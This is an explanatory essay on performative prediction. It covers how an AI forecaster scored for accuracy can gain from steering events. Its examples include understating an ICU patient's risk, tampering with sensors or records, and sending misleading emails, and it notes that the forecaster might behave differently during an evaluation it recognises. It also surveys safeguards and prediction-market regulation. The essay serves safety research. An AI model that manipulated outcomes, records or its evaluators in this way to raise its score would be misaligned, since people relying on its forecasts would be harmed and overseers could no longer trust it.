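In the concert and bank examples, a higher forecast makes the event more likely. A warning often makes it less likely. In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will be destroyed, the inhabitants repent, and the city survives. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a modern version in which officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. In its simplified model, an outbreak always happens without distancing and never happens with it. Any forecast above 50% therefore prevents the outbreak, while any other forecast lets it happen. No forecast is correct, because the officials' response changes abruptly at 50%.

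If people respond gradually, a correct warning exists, but the forecaster still has a reason to distort it. Suppose f(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.5*p*, so higher forecasts lead to more precautions. The honest fixed point is again 60%, but a forecast of 57.5% maximizes the expected Brier reward. That forecast leads to fewer precautions and a real chance of 61.25%. The forecaster slightly understates a likely danger because its expected reward rises when the danger becomes more certain. If the danger is unlikely, exaggerating it increases the expected reward.

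The distortion can be deadly when treatment depends on whether a forecast crosses a threshold. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hypothetical intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. There is no fixed point, because any forecast up to 70% leaves the risk at 90% and any higher forecast lowers it to 20%.

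The forecaster gets its highest average Brier reward, −0.13, by announcing 70%. This is the closest it can get to 90% without triggering the extra care. Announcing 71% would reduce the risk of death to 20%, but the average reward would be only −0.42. Announcing 90%, the patient's true risk without extra care, would give −0.65. The forecast with the highest reward is 20 percentage points too low and leaves the patient without the extra care.

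The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, but this gives the forecaster a new incentive to influence whether the hospital provides the extra care.

### Forecasts that survive retraining

A forecaster that works out which announcement will earn the most would choose 70% in the hospital and 100% for the concert. Ordinary training doesn't necessarily produce such a forecaster. Developers often fit a model to recent outcomes, release it, collect new outcomes and fit it again. They treat each batch of outcomes as given, even though the previous model influenced it.

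*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes performatively stable forecasts from performatively optimal ones. A forecast is stable if no other forecast would have scored better on the outcomes that followed its release. It is optimal if no other forecast would score better when each is scored on the outcomes it would itself produce. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the honest fixed points.

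In the concert example, 60% is stable and 100% is optimal under the Brier reward. If the website announces 100%, the concert sells out 80% of the time, so retraining lowers the forecast to 80%. The next forecasts are 70%, 65% and 62.5%, with the distance from 60% halving each time.

Retraining doesn't always settle on a stable forecast. According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), the standard convergence results require outcomes to respond weakly to the model relative to the curvature of the loss. For a single probability and the Brier reward, this condition holds if a one-point change in the forecast always moves the outcome by less than one point. The hospital doesn't meet this condition. A 90% forecast triggers the extra care, so 20% of patients die. A model refitted to those deaths predicts 20%, so the hospital withholds the care and 90% die. Hudson notes that with small training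 steps, the forecast instead fluctuates around the 70% threshold.

A forecaster that chooses at random can still be stable on average in such cases. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, however the outcomes respond, algorithms achieve stability if they have low regret, meaning that no fixed model would have done much better in hindsight. A single stable model, by contrast, may not exist or may be extremely hard to compute. Perdomo proves a similar result about calibration, the property that events forecast at 70% happen 70% of the time. A forecaster that may randomise can efficiently find forecasts that stay calibrated however they influence the outcomes.

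This kind of calibration can be worth very little. Suppose the hospital's forecaster announced a 70% risk of death for five patients in every seven and 70.1% for the other two. Only the second group would receive extra care, and 70% of all the patients would die, as forecast. The forecasts would pass a check that grouped them to the nearest percentage point, although giving everyone extra care would have reduced the death rate to 20%.

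Perdomo gives an example in which an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who randomises between 50% and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated but has an average squared error of 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Announcing 0% or 100% gives an error of only 0.01, because the outcome then matches the forecast 99% of the time.

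Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should steer outcomes and that calibration is too modest a goal. Oesterheld and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same distinction. They prefer an AI that reports honestly and doesn't choose outcomes to suit its score. The two views fit different situations. A hospital wants its predictions to save lives and can build that aim into the loss function. But if a forecaster rewarded only for accuracy can steer outcomes, it will steer towards whatever is easiest to predict, whether or not anyone benefits.

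It therefore matters which of the two kinds of forecaster training produces. Hudson lists several ways to get one that steers even if nobody trains it to do so:

- The model may search through possible forecasts and choose the one with the highest expected score.
- Developers or the market may keep the models that score best, and some of those may score well because they influence outcomes.
- A model trained only on past events may start to take its influence into account once it has some.
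- Developers may build powerful models by a method that doesn't use gradient-based updates.

### Paying for honesty instead of accuracy

Another approach is to change what the forecaster earns. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds an audit, in which the forecaster risks a fine for misreporting. In one of Chan's models, the event's probability moves part of the way from its original value towards the forecast. The concert example fits this model, with a probability that starts at 60% and moves halfway to the forecast.

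Adding a fine to a proper scoring rule reduces exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the expected fine is *k*/2 times the squared distance between the forecast and the original probability. With *k* = 1, the best forecast for the concert under the Brier reward falls from 100% to 70%, and with *k* = 10 it falls to 61%. No finite fine brings it to exactly 60%, because the fine for a very small exaggeration is almost zero. Chan proves this for every strictly proper rule, unless the original probability is 0%, 50% or 100%.

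Chan's solution pays the forecaster a flat amount minus the expected fine. The forecaster then gains nothing from making the event predictable and does best by reporting the original probability. This resembles paying an expert a salary and punishing false reports.

The audit is difficult because the auditor needs some independent evidence of the original probability. The chance of catching the forecaster has to rise as the forecast moves further from that probability. Chan acknowledges that a false forecast may look as plausible as the true one, and that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. A developer can easily subtract points in training, but has to know which forecasts to penalize.

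The original probability may also be the wrong thing to report. In Chan's second model, a confident election forecast makes the race closer, perhaps because the favourite's supporters stay at home. If the favourite's original chance is 90%, announcing 90% reduces it to 64%. That forecast would pass the audit as honest, although it would mislead anyone who relied on it after publication.

Boeken and colleagues still judge forecasts by what actually happens. They prove that an ordinary scoring rule can't, in general, ensure that a correct performative forecast scores highest, even when one exists. They instead propose penalizing the forecaster only for misreporting, not for the event's unpredictability. In the concert example, announcing 60% would then carry no penalty, and announcing 100% would carry a penalty of 0.04. The forecaster would also be indifferent between the three fixed points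 in the bank example.

Separating the two parts of the error requires several outcomes that follow the same forecast. If the website announced 60% for twenty similar concerts, one could compare 60% with the share that sold out and subtract a correction for chance variation. Two outcomes are enough for an estimate that is right on average, though very noisy, but a presidential election provides only one.

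The proof also assumes that the forecaster knows how the event responds to the forecast. A forecaster that doesn't know this still has an incentive to interfere. For example, if it can't tell whether 10% or 90% of the concerts will sell out, it would gain by pushing the share to a level it can predict.

### Accurate forecasts that do harm

Even a forecaster that always reports an honest fixed point can cause harm. In *Predicting perverse donors*, a LessWrong post, Armstrong imagines a donor who has written a cheque for £1,000,000 but first asks the recipient to predict the gift. Whatever the prediction, the donor gives £1 less, so the only accurate prediction is £0. If the donor instead gave £1 more, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction would be the limit. The result depends only on the donor's reaction, not on the original cheque. If the donor could also impose fines,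 the accurate prediction could be far below zero, so a fixed point can be arbitrarily bad.

The argument works only if the donor's reaction is strong as well as perverse. This donor matches every change in the prediction pound for pound. If the donor instead moved only halfway from £1,000,000 towards the prediction and then subtracted £1, the accurate prediction would be £999,998. In general, if the outcome moves by at most a fraction *L* of any change in the forecast, the accurate forecast differs from the original outcome by at most 1/(1 − *L*) times the initial disturbance, which here is £1. That limit is twice the disturbance when *L* is one half and a hundred times when it is 0.99.

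Armstrong accepts that most donors are not like this and that self-fulfilling predictions usually tip situations that were already close. The greater worry is a prediction that gives people a new idea. The owner of a company that makes $100,000 a year asks an AI for next year's profit, and the AI answers zero. The owner concludes that something terrible is coming and closes the company, which makes the answer correct. If the AI had predicted $10 million, the owner might have cancelled every ordinary project and put all the money into the one gamble that could earn that much.

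A commenter on the post objects that a simple predictor trained on past data would never find such answers, because the data contain no examples of them. Armstrong replies that it could learn to find them gradually. People already adjust their behaviour a little in response to ordinary forecasts, so a system that learns which forecasts help bring about what they predict is also learning to influence people. This is a conjecture about future systems, and it assumes that training continues after people start reading the forecasts.

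Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) argue in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* that performative systems give developers and regulators new responsibilities, and that researchers on algorithmic fairness have paid little attention to them. In the company's case, the forecast would pass an accuracy check, even though a forecast of $100,000 might have been just as accurate and kept the company open.

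## How can one tell whether an event is beyond a forecaster's influence?

An event is beyond a forecaster's influence if the chance of a "yes" in the outcome record would be the same whatever the forecaster said or did. This is a causal question, which one can't settle from the forecaster's accuracy or from the fact that events often follow high forecasts. Rain follows forecasts of 90% more often than forecasts of 10%, but making a weather model report 10% tomorrow would not make rain less likely.

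In causal inference, do(*d*) means an intervention that sets a decision to *d*, whatever the decision-maker would otherwise have chosen. An event is exogenous if the probability that it happens, P(yes | do(*d*)), is the same for every decision *d* the forecaster could make, including sending emails and making purchases as well as giving forecasts. The ordinary conditional probability, P(yes | *d*), can still vary, and for a skilled forecaster it should, because a skilled forecaster reports 90% mostly when the event is likely anyway.

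### Causal influence diagrams

A diagram can help show whether a forecaster can influence an event and whether doing so could increase its reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a causal influence diagram, which is a graph of a decision, the things it might affect and the reward. An arrow means that one item directly affects another. Arrows into the decision show what the decision-maker knows when it chooses. The arrows never form a loop, and none leads out of the reward.

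In the forecasting case, the decision is the forecaster's whole choice of what to report and what else to do. If the event is exogenous and the record is secure, the diagram has only two chains:

- background conditions → evidence → decision → reward
- background conditions → event → record → reward

The decision has an arrow straight to the reward because the scoring formula uses the reported probability, and the formula's other input is the record. The two chains start from the same conditions, so evidence can help predict the event, but no arrow leads from the decision to the event or the record.

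Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can have an incentive to control an item only if a path that follows the arrows forwards runs from the agent's decision through that item to the reward. The diagram above has no such path through the event, so the forecaster can raise its expected reward only by reporting a better number.

By the precise definition, there is an instrumental control incentive on an item if letting the decision affect that item separately from everything else would change the expected reward under every optimal policy. For the concert whose chance of selling out is 0.3 + 0.5*p* after a forecast of *p*, the Brier reward is highest when the website announces 100%, which makes the chance 80%. If the scoring formula still used 100% but ticket buyers reacted as if the website had announced 60%, the chance would fall to 60% and the average reward would fall from −0.20 to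 −0.40. The website therefore has an incentive to control ticket sales. If buyers ignored forecasts, changing the forecast they reacted to would not affect the reward.

A path shows only that an incentive is possible. Suppose the chance of a sellout were 0.4 + 0.2*p* instead. The website's best announcement would be 50%, which is also the honest one, and it would score −0.25 whether or not the concert sold out. The path would still exist, but the website would have no control incentive. It would have one if it could also buy the tickets, because it could then announce 100% and make the concert sell out.

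### Tracing the three routes

Each of the three routes to a higher score adds a different path to the diagram.

| Route | Path | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast | decision → readers → event → record → reward | Depositors read a forecast of a bank run and withdraw their money |
| Other actions | decision → event → record → reward | A purchasing system delays a shipment by confusing the supplier |
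| The record | decision → record → reward | A forecaster interferes with a pollution sensor |

A forecaster may be able to change the record of an event without changing the event itself. Whoever warmed the Paris thermometer changed the recorded temperature without changing the weather. So even after showing that a forecaster can't affect an event, a developer still has to check whether it can affect the instrument, the person who reads it or the database that stores the reading.

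All three paths end with the arrow from the record to the reward. Removing that arrow would block them all, but the reward would then no longer depend on what happened.

Sometimes the reward can be based on a substitute for the real outcome. Everitt and colleagues consider a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for each click, which gives it an incentive to change the user's opinions, since an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts. Changing the user's opinions then no longer affects the reward, provided that the model describes the original user and does not include the effect of earlier posts.

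A developer could similarly score a forecaster against estimates that a panel of experts had sealed beforehand. The forecaster would gain nothing from changing the event, but it would learn to copy the panel's mistakes, so this would be a poor way to train it to outperform the panel.

### Value of control

A forecaster would gain from controlling a distant star, if it could. Everitt and colleagues capture this with a separate concept, value of control. An item has positive value of control if the decision-maker could earn a higher expected reward by also choosing how that item behaves. In the diagram, this requires only a path from the item to the reward, whether or not the decision can reach the item. (Their theorem first removes any arrows into the decision that carry information an optimal decision-maker can ignore.)

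Suppose the star has a 50% chance of flaring tonight. An honest forecast scores −0.25 on average under the Brier reward. A forecaster that could decide whether the star flared would score 0, a gain of 0.25 points. In general, the gain from controlling an event with probability *q* is *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.09 points at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%.

A forecaster has a control incentive only if influencing the event would improve its score and it is able to do so. Influencing an exogenous event would usually improve the score, so these events are safe only because the forecaster can't influence them. For example, it may be safe for years to reward a system for predicting whether a reservoir will fall below a certain level, until the water company lets the same system schedule the pumps. The diagram then has an arrow from the system's decision to the water level, even though the scoring formula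 is the same. Developers therefore have to repeat the check whenever a forecaster gets a new tool, more money or a larger audience.

Everitt and colleagues deliberately exclude side effects from their definition of a control incentive, so a forecaster without one could still cause harm by accident, such as by setting off a bank run.

### Drawing the diagram correctly

The proof is only as reliable as the diagram it uses. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that one must already know what affects what, but note that a system's design often provides part of the answer. A developer knows which record enters the scoring formula and which tools the system has, but it is much harder to know how readers will react.

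Leaving an arrow out of a causal diagram is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it means that there is no effect at all. One way to look for missing arrows is to list everything that receives the forecaster's output, including websites, other programs and people it could pay or persuade, and then list everyone and everything that could alter the record. Anything on both lists is a possible path from the forecaster to the record.

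The list of ways a forecaster can influence an event has to cover what it could do as well as what it has done. A forecaster may have used its email account only to request public reports, but it could use the same account to mislead a supplier. Its logs can therefore prove that it has a way to influence the event, but they can't rule that out.

The diagram also doesn't show how strong an influence is. A bot with three readers and a system that advises a central bank may both have a path to next month's interest rate. If the diagram includes an arrow for every conceivable effect, few events of practical interest will count as beyond the forecaster's influence. When the forecaster can affect the event only through the forecast itself, the earlier limit on distortion helps, because the forecast with the highest Brier reward stays close to the truth if the event responds only weakly. Using that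 limit requires an estimate of how strongly the event responds.

### Withholding forecasts at random

A developer can measure the effect of publication with an experiment. The forecaster first answers a large set of questions without knowing which forecasts will be published. The developer then tosses a coin for each forecast to decide whether to publish it or seal it until the outcome is known. Because the forecasts are assigned to the two groups at random, a difference in outcomes that is too large to be chance must come from publication.

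Counting "yes" outcomes could miss the effect, because forecasts might make some events more likely and others less likely. It is better to count how often events turned out the way the forecaster thought more likely. The table shows how many questions the experiment needs for an 80% chance of detecting a shift at the usual 5% significance level.

| Share when sealed | Share when published | Questions in each group |
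|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | about 39,000 |
| 50% | 55% | about 1,570 |
| 50% | 60% | about 390 |
| 70% | 75% | about 1,250 |
| 90% | 95% | about 435 |

These are large numbers for questions about real events. With fifty questions, as in the Metaculus Cup, the experiment could reliably detect a shift from 50% only if publication raised the share to about 86%.

A negative result also does not rule out influence. If 1,570 questions in each group showed no difference, the 95% confidence interval would still run from about −3.5 to 3.5 percentage points. The average can also miss rare but serious cases. If publication turned one event in a thousand, such as a bank run, from even odds into a certainty, the overall share of events that occur would rise by only 0.05 percentage points.

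Published forecasts can also affect the group whose forecasts are kept secret. A published forecast about one bank may frighten the customers of another bank whose forecast is secret. Both groups then change, so the comparison understates the forecaster's influence. The result may also become outdated as the forecaster gains readers.

Sealing a forecast only stops it from influencing events through its readers. The forecaster could still send an email about every question or tamper with every record. To detect this, the developer could randomly withhold some questions from the forecaster and compare them with the ones it answered under seal. A separate panel could judge which outcome looked more likely for each question in both groups. But a capable forecaster might recognise the experiment and leave the events alone until it was over.

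Researchers can sometimes detect influence by studying a change that nobody randomised. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied what happened after Polymarket launched a contract on Bitcoin's price over five minutes. Orders for Bitcoin itself jumped around the moments that settled the bets, and large price reversals followed. Without a random control group, other explanations remain possible in principle, but the timing is strong evidence that traders were moving the price to win their bets, even though Bitcoin trades around the world.

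### The regulator's test

US law already requires exchanges to judge whether someone could manipulate a contract. Under *§ 38.200 Core Principle 3* (eCFR text as of August 2026), an exchange may list "only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation."

The word "readily" makes this test looser than the diagram's. An exchange may list a contract that someone could manipulate only with great difficulty, but an event fails the strict causal test if there is even one path by which the forecaster could influence it. The rule also covers manipulation of the contract's price, which a trader can sometimes achieve with false rumours or large orders without affecting the event.

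The exchange makes the first judgement by certifying that a new contract complies with the law. It has to file the certificate with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) only one business day before trading begins. Exchanges certified about 1,600 event contracts in 2025, compared with an average of about five a year from 2006 to 2020. These figures come from the CFTC's March notice, *Prediction Markets* (2026). In it, the agency asked the public how to decide whether an event contract is readily susceptible to manipulation, and what to do about events that one person or a small group controls.

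The notice quotes a legal definition that is closer to the causal test. Under that definition, the events a contract can cover include occurrences "beyond the control of the parties" to the contract. This leaves a gap if a trader can pay someone who is not a party to bring the event about.

CFTC staff issued an advisory along with the notice. It created no new obligations, but contracts that depend on one person's action may now attract closer attention, according to JD Supra's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*. CME Group (2026), which runs large futures exchanges and has a commercial interest in the rules, argued in a July letter that the existing test is adequate but that some exchanges ignore it. It said no responsible exchange would certify a contract on an event that one person entirely controls and might trade on, but it pointed to many such listings,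 including "mention markets", where people bet on whether a speaker will use a particular word.

The CFTC's 2026 rule concerns the agency's separate power, granted by Congress, to ban event contracts that are contrary to the public interest and involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or something similar. In its June proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the agency explained how it would apply this list, and kept that review separate from the exchanges' duty to avoid contracts that can be manipulated. It approved a final rule on 4 December, as Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) reported. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026).

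Part of the June proposal resembles tracing the paths to an outcome in a diagram. A contract on whether the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro leaves office by a certain date would count as involving assassination, because a killing is one way he could leave. An exchange could avoid this by rewriting the contract to cover only listed peaceful exits, such as an electoral defeat or a resignation. The contract would then no longer pay out on a killing, but the event still wouldn't be exogenous, because a trader with enough influence could arrange a resignation.

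The proposal also shows that an event can be beyond anyone's influence and still not be worth forecasting. The agency thought that contracts on purely random events, such as the spin of a roulette wheel, were likely to be contrary to the public interest because no trader can know anything useful about the result. A fair wheel protected from tampering would pass the causal test, but rewarding an AI for predicting its spins would teach the AI almost nothing about forecasting.

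### Contracts that change their own outcomes

Prediction markets are defended as a way to collect what traders know about an event. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Jonker & Victoria on Chaos Contracts*, 2026), Julian Jonker and Violet Victoria argue that this defence assumes act-state independence, meaning that trading a contract doesn't affect the probability of its outcome. They call a contract act-sensitive if trading it does affect that probability. Its price is then an incentive to bring the outcome about, and they use the name "chaos contracts" because such incentives encourage traders to disrupt settled institutions.

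The incentive to change an outcome is especially strong when the act that changes it is otherwise innocent. A speaker can win a mention market by slipping the word "avocado" into a speech. This breaks no law and harms nobody, so little deters the speaker except possible embarrassment, whereas someone who would have to commit arson to win a bet risks prison.

Jonker and Victoria find that sorting contracts by subject matter is insufficient because it misses a long tail of contracts on subjects that look harmless. For example, the agency said in its June proposal that contracts on legislative votes and on who will win an award would generally fall outside its list. Yet a single legislator may decide a close vote, and a single juror may decide an award that almost no other trader can influence. These contracts still have to pass the separate manipulation test, but one can tell little from their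 subject about who can influence them.

They also doubt that regulators can solve the problem by policing traders. A rule against harmful conduct would miss innocent acts that affect the outcome, while a rule against every such act would prohibit useful activities. Excluding people because of their jobs or relationships also fails, because it is hard to know in advance who will be able to influence an event. A list of barred traders could include the award's jurors, but not a stranger who later befriends one of them.

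An AI developer has some advantages over a regulator, because it can see which tools a forecaster has and can stop asking the forecaster about work the forecaster manages. But subject labels are no more reliable for AI, and a penalty for lying or breaking the law would not apply to a truthful email timed to change someone's decision.

Jonker and Victoria instead propose designing contracts so that influencing the outcome costs more and pays less. They draw on insurance law, which generally stops people from insuring a stranger's life and then profiting from the death. Event contracts have no equivalent rule, so Jonker and Victoria suggest making the basis for settling a contract harder to manipulate, limiting how much each trader can hold and, if necessary, refusing to list the contract.

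A limit on traders' holdings deters interference only if interfering would cost more than a trader could win. Even then, several traders could profit by sharing the cost, or one trader could profit by using several accounts. When training an AI, a developer could also give a question less weight in the reward, but this would reduce the incentive to research it. Nobody knows how small the reward would have to be to keep a model from, for example, sending a misleading email to influence the outcome.

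Refusing to list a contract avoids that calculation. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* recommends excluding contracts that give traders an incentive to influence the outcome, while protecting trading by people who just know more than others. A prediction market loses business and a public forecast each time it excludes a contract. A developer who needs training questions can often replace a doubtful one, and can still ask the forecaster about the excluded event without rewarding the answer.

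## Which kinds of events are safe, and which are not?

A developer who wants to replace a doubtful question needs to know where to find safer ones. Subject labels don't settle the matter, but some subjects offer far more safe questions than others. Four questions help to compare them:

- Can the forecaster affect the event by acting?
- Can the forecast affect the event when people read it?
- Can the forecaster alter the outcome record?
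- How would greater capability change these answers?

The answers below are for an AI that can browse the web, send emails and spend a few thousand dollars, and whose forecasts some members of the public read. Few future events pass the strict causal test, so the verdicts also depend on how the resources needed to interfere compare with the most reward the AI could gain by interfering.

### Events that have already happened

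An AI forecaster can't change who won a mayoral election in 1987. If it doesn't know the winner, it can still make a forecast, and a developer can score that forecast in the usual way.

The record of a past event may not exist yet, so an AI could still influence it. Suppose a drug trial has treated its last patient but nobody has analysed the data. The patients have already recovered or not, but the statisticians still have to decide how to account for those who dropped out, and a persuasive email could influence that decision. Similarly, a company's accountants may still have some discretion over which of last quarter's sales to count.

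The safest questions are about events that have already happened and been recorded, where the developer has stored a copy of the record out of the forecaster's reach. A more capable forecaster might be better at breaking into an archive or forging a document, but it still couldn't change the past. Developers already train forecasters on past events, though this doesn't establish how a model will behave when it forecasts future ones.

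### Mathematics and computation

Neither a forecaster nor its readers can change whether a particular 300-digit number is prime. The forecaster could work out the answer with enough computing time, but that would be research rather than interference.

A small change of wording removes this protection. Whether anyone will publish a proof of a theorem by December depends on what mathematicians choose to work on. A forecaster could help them, distract them or publish its own proof.

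Computations are safe only if the program and its inputs are final before the forecaster answers. If the forecaster can edit the settings of a climate model, it can influence the model's output. The recorded result can also be wrong. A forecaster that submits its own proof to an automatic checker could exploit a bug in the checker, and a more capable forecaster would find subtler bugs. Running two independently written checkers on separate machines makes this much harder.

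### Asteroid paths

People can have some influence over an asteroid's path, even though it is a standard example of an event beyond anyone's control. In September 2022, NASA changed the orbit of Dimorphos, an asteroid 170 metres wide that circles a larger one called Didymos, by deliberately crashing its DART spacecraft into it.

The crash shortened Dimorphos's 12-hour orbit by 33 minutes. It also changed the pair's 770-day orbit around the Sun by 0.15 seconds. According to NASA, this was the first time a human-made object had measurably altered the path of a celestial body around the Sun. DART could not have put the pair on a collision course with Earth.

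A change of 0.15 seconds per orbit would add up to about 7 seconds in a century, if nothing else disturbed the asteroids. Earth takes about 7 minutes to travel its own diameter, so even after a century this push could only change the outcome if an asteroid would otherwise narrowly hit or narrowly miss Earth. But a smaller asteroid is easier to move. *Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos* reports that Dimorphos's speed around Didymos changed by 2.7 millimetres per second. The table shows the change in speed needed to shift an asteroid by one Earth radius, about 6,400 kilometres, if it moved in a straight line.

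| Time before the asteroid reaches Earth | Change in speed |
|---|---|
| One week | 10.5 metres per second |
| One year | 20 centimetres per second |
| Ten years | 2 centimetres per second |
| Fifty years | 4 millimetres per second |

In a real orbit, a push along the asteroid's path usually shifts it further than this over several years. With only a week left, though, deflecting the asteroid is hopeless. *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (Sagan and Ostro, 1994) estimated that a single push of more than about 1 metre per second would break an asteroid apart. A question about next week's flyby is therefore about as safe as a question about the future can be, but one about an impact in fifty years is not.

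Sagan and Ostro worried about people who might want an asteroid to hit Earth. Any method of pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push harmless ones towards it. They thought this would be harder, but not by orders of magnitude. They calculated that nuclear explosions with a total yield of about 60 megatons could direct the asteroid 1991 OA into Earth in 2070. Of the roughly 100 large Earth-crossing asteroids known in 1994, only about one a century would pass close enough for this. If astronomers found nearly all of the estimated 2,000, one might pass close enough within a few years.

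They recommended developing the technology only after someone had found a threatening asteroid, since surveys would probably give decades of warning. In *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, Founders Pledge, which advises donors, disagrees about how urgent the danger is. Either way, a forecaster with a few thousand dollars has no rockets or nuclear weapons. But the warning shows that asteroid questions are safe only while nobody who wants to change the answer is able to.

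The forecast itself may be the more realistic influence on the outcome. If a trusted forecaster announced that an asteroid would hit Earth in forty years, governments would try to deflect it, and the forecast might prevent the impact. Governments wouldn't launch a mission in response to a forecast that an asteroid will pass at ten times the distance of the Moon.

A forecaster scored on its own also has little to gain. Sagan and Ostro put the odds against discovering a dangerous asteroid in the 21st century at about 5,000 to 1. An honest forecast of 1 in 5,000 averages −0.0002 under the Brier reward, so complete control over the event would raise that average by only 0.0002 points.

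The record of an asteroid's orbit is hard to falsify because so many people can look at the sky. *Orbital period change of Dimorphos due to the DART kinetic impact* (2023) reports that two independent methods gave the same figure for the change in Dimorphos's orbit around its companion asteroid, Didymos. Researchers measured the change in the pair's path around the Sun using radar, telescopes and 22 observations by volunteers around the world, who timed when the asteroid blocked the light of distant stars.

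### Weather

People can already change the weather slightly by seeding clouds with tiny particles, usually silver iodide, to produce rain or snow. *Cloud Seeding Technology* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, reviewed studies that estimated the extra precipitation at 0 to 20%. Seeding works only when suitable clouds are present, and its effects are hard to measure.

This is enough to affect some questions. Suppose a forecaster has to predict whether at least 20 millimetres of rain will fall in a valley. Seeding that added the full 20% would change the answer only if between 16.7 and 20 millimetres would have fallen without it. Seeding could not produce a storm from a clear sky. A question about temperature, or about rain over a whole country, would be harder to influence.

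It may be impossible to find out afterwards whether anyone seeded the clouds. US law requires operators to report their activities to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which publishes the reports. But GAO's *Weather Modification* (2026) found that four of the ten states with weather modification activities had publicly reported some that were missing from the agency's database, and estimated that 78% of the initial reports contained at least one error.

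Severe storms are much harder to control. In 1961 researchers flew eight canisters of silver iodide into Tropical Cyclone Esther and then observed a loss of energy near the eyewall from another aircraft. The US Project Stormfury pursued the idea until the early 1980s without confirming a robust effect. *Convex Optimization of Initial Perturbations toward Quantitative Weather Control* (2024) found that no study had yet controlled severe weather in the real world.

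The long-term worry about weather is that it is chaotic. Small disturbances in the atmosphere grow, so a tiny push in the right place could in principle redirect a storm. Even an email that makes someone drive to work may change the weather on some distant day. The forecaster can't exploit this, because it can't tell which email would bring rain and which would prevent it. It would have to calculate the effect of a disturbance in advance, and a system that gets better at forecasting the weather also gets closer to being able to do that and steer it.

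Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, tried such a calculation on a simulated cyclone. Their controller worked from imperfect observations and one-hour forecasts rather than the storm's true state. Every hour for three days, it chose where to remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air. Drying small areas about 250 kilometres from the centre weakened the storm, except when the researchers limited the controller to the smallest interventions.

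Each area could be under 1,000 square kilometres, compared with around 100,000 in an earlier study of ocean cooling. But lowering the humidity of the bottom 500 metres of air over 1,000 square kilometres by 0.5 grams per kilogram, as in the simulation, would mean removing nearly 300,000 tonnes of water vapour. Sawada and colleagues do not present this as a practical method.

Control of the atmosphere also has theoretical limits. *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems* (Sawada, 2026) argues that nobody could steer the whole atmosphere along a chosen path. At best, a controller could keep a small region close to that path for a limited time, the control window, before disturbances arrive from outside. Under the approximate formula for this window, doubling the strength of the control extends it by at most the time the outside disturbances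 take to double. In 100 pairs of simulations of a simpler chaotic system, the window also varied greatly with the starting conditions, even with identical controls.

AI may reduce the computation needed to find the right push. In *Instability-Aware Perturbations of Extreme Events in an AI Weather Foundation Model*, Liu, Huang and Lall (2026) added disturbances resembling cloud seeding to Aurora, an AI weather model, and lowered the peak intensity of a simulated storm at landfall. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) takes a similar approach to rainfall, because conventional weather models require too much computation for large numbers of experiments. It also mentions a Japanese research programme that aims to reduce the intensity of heavy rain by 2050. However, an AI model may respond to an artificial disturbance differently from the real atmosphere.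 According to *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025), calculating the best time, place and size of a push in a full model of the atmosphere is still computationally impractical.

For now, weather a few days ahead is a good subject for rewarded forecasts, provided the question isn't about local rainfall near a threshold. People's responses to a forecast have almost no effect on the weather, although someone may seed clouds if the forecast says they will be suitable. The greatest weakness is that someone could tamper with the recorded measurement, as the heated thermometer in Paris suggests.

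### Earthquakes and epidemics

No forecaster can cause or prevent a magnitude 7 earthquake on a major fault. Small earthquakes are less safe to ask about than large ones, because people have triggered them by pumping wastewater underground and by filling reservoirs. A forecaster that advises an oil company on where to pump could affect whether the area has a magnitude 3 earthquake this year. Large earthquakes are also hard to fake, because seismometers around the world record them. Agencies sometimes disagree about an earthquake's magnitude by 0.1 or 0.2, so a question about whether one will reach magnitude 6.0 should name the agency whose figure will be used and say whether later revisions count.

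Epidemics depend heavily on human behaviour, even though they look like natural events, and a forecast can change that behaviour, as in the example of social distancing. The number of confirmed cases also depends on how many people get tested, so a health ministry that stops paying for tests can halve the official count without preventing any infections.

Epidemics become more dangerous to ask about as AI systems become more capable. A system with advanced knowledge of biology could help start an outbreak, which is probably easier than stopping one. The chance of this may be very small, but developers have no good reason to reward a system more when an outbreak it predicted occurs. It is safer to ask about a viral property that biologists have already measured.

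### Official statistics and market prices

An inflation figure combines tens of thousands of prices, so one shop that doubles the price of bread will hardly affect it. Similarly, the legal definition that the CFTC quotes in its March notice covers certain economic indexes if the underlying prices or values are "not within the control of any party" to the contract.

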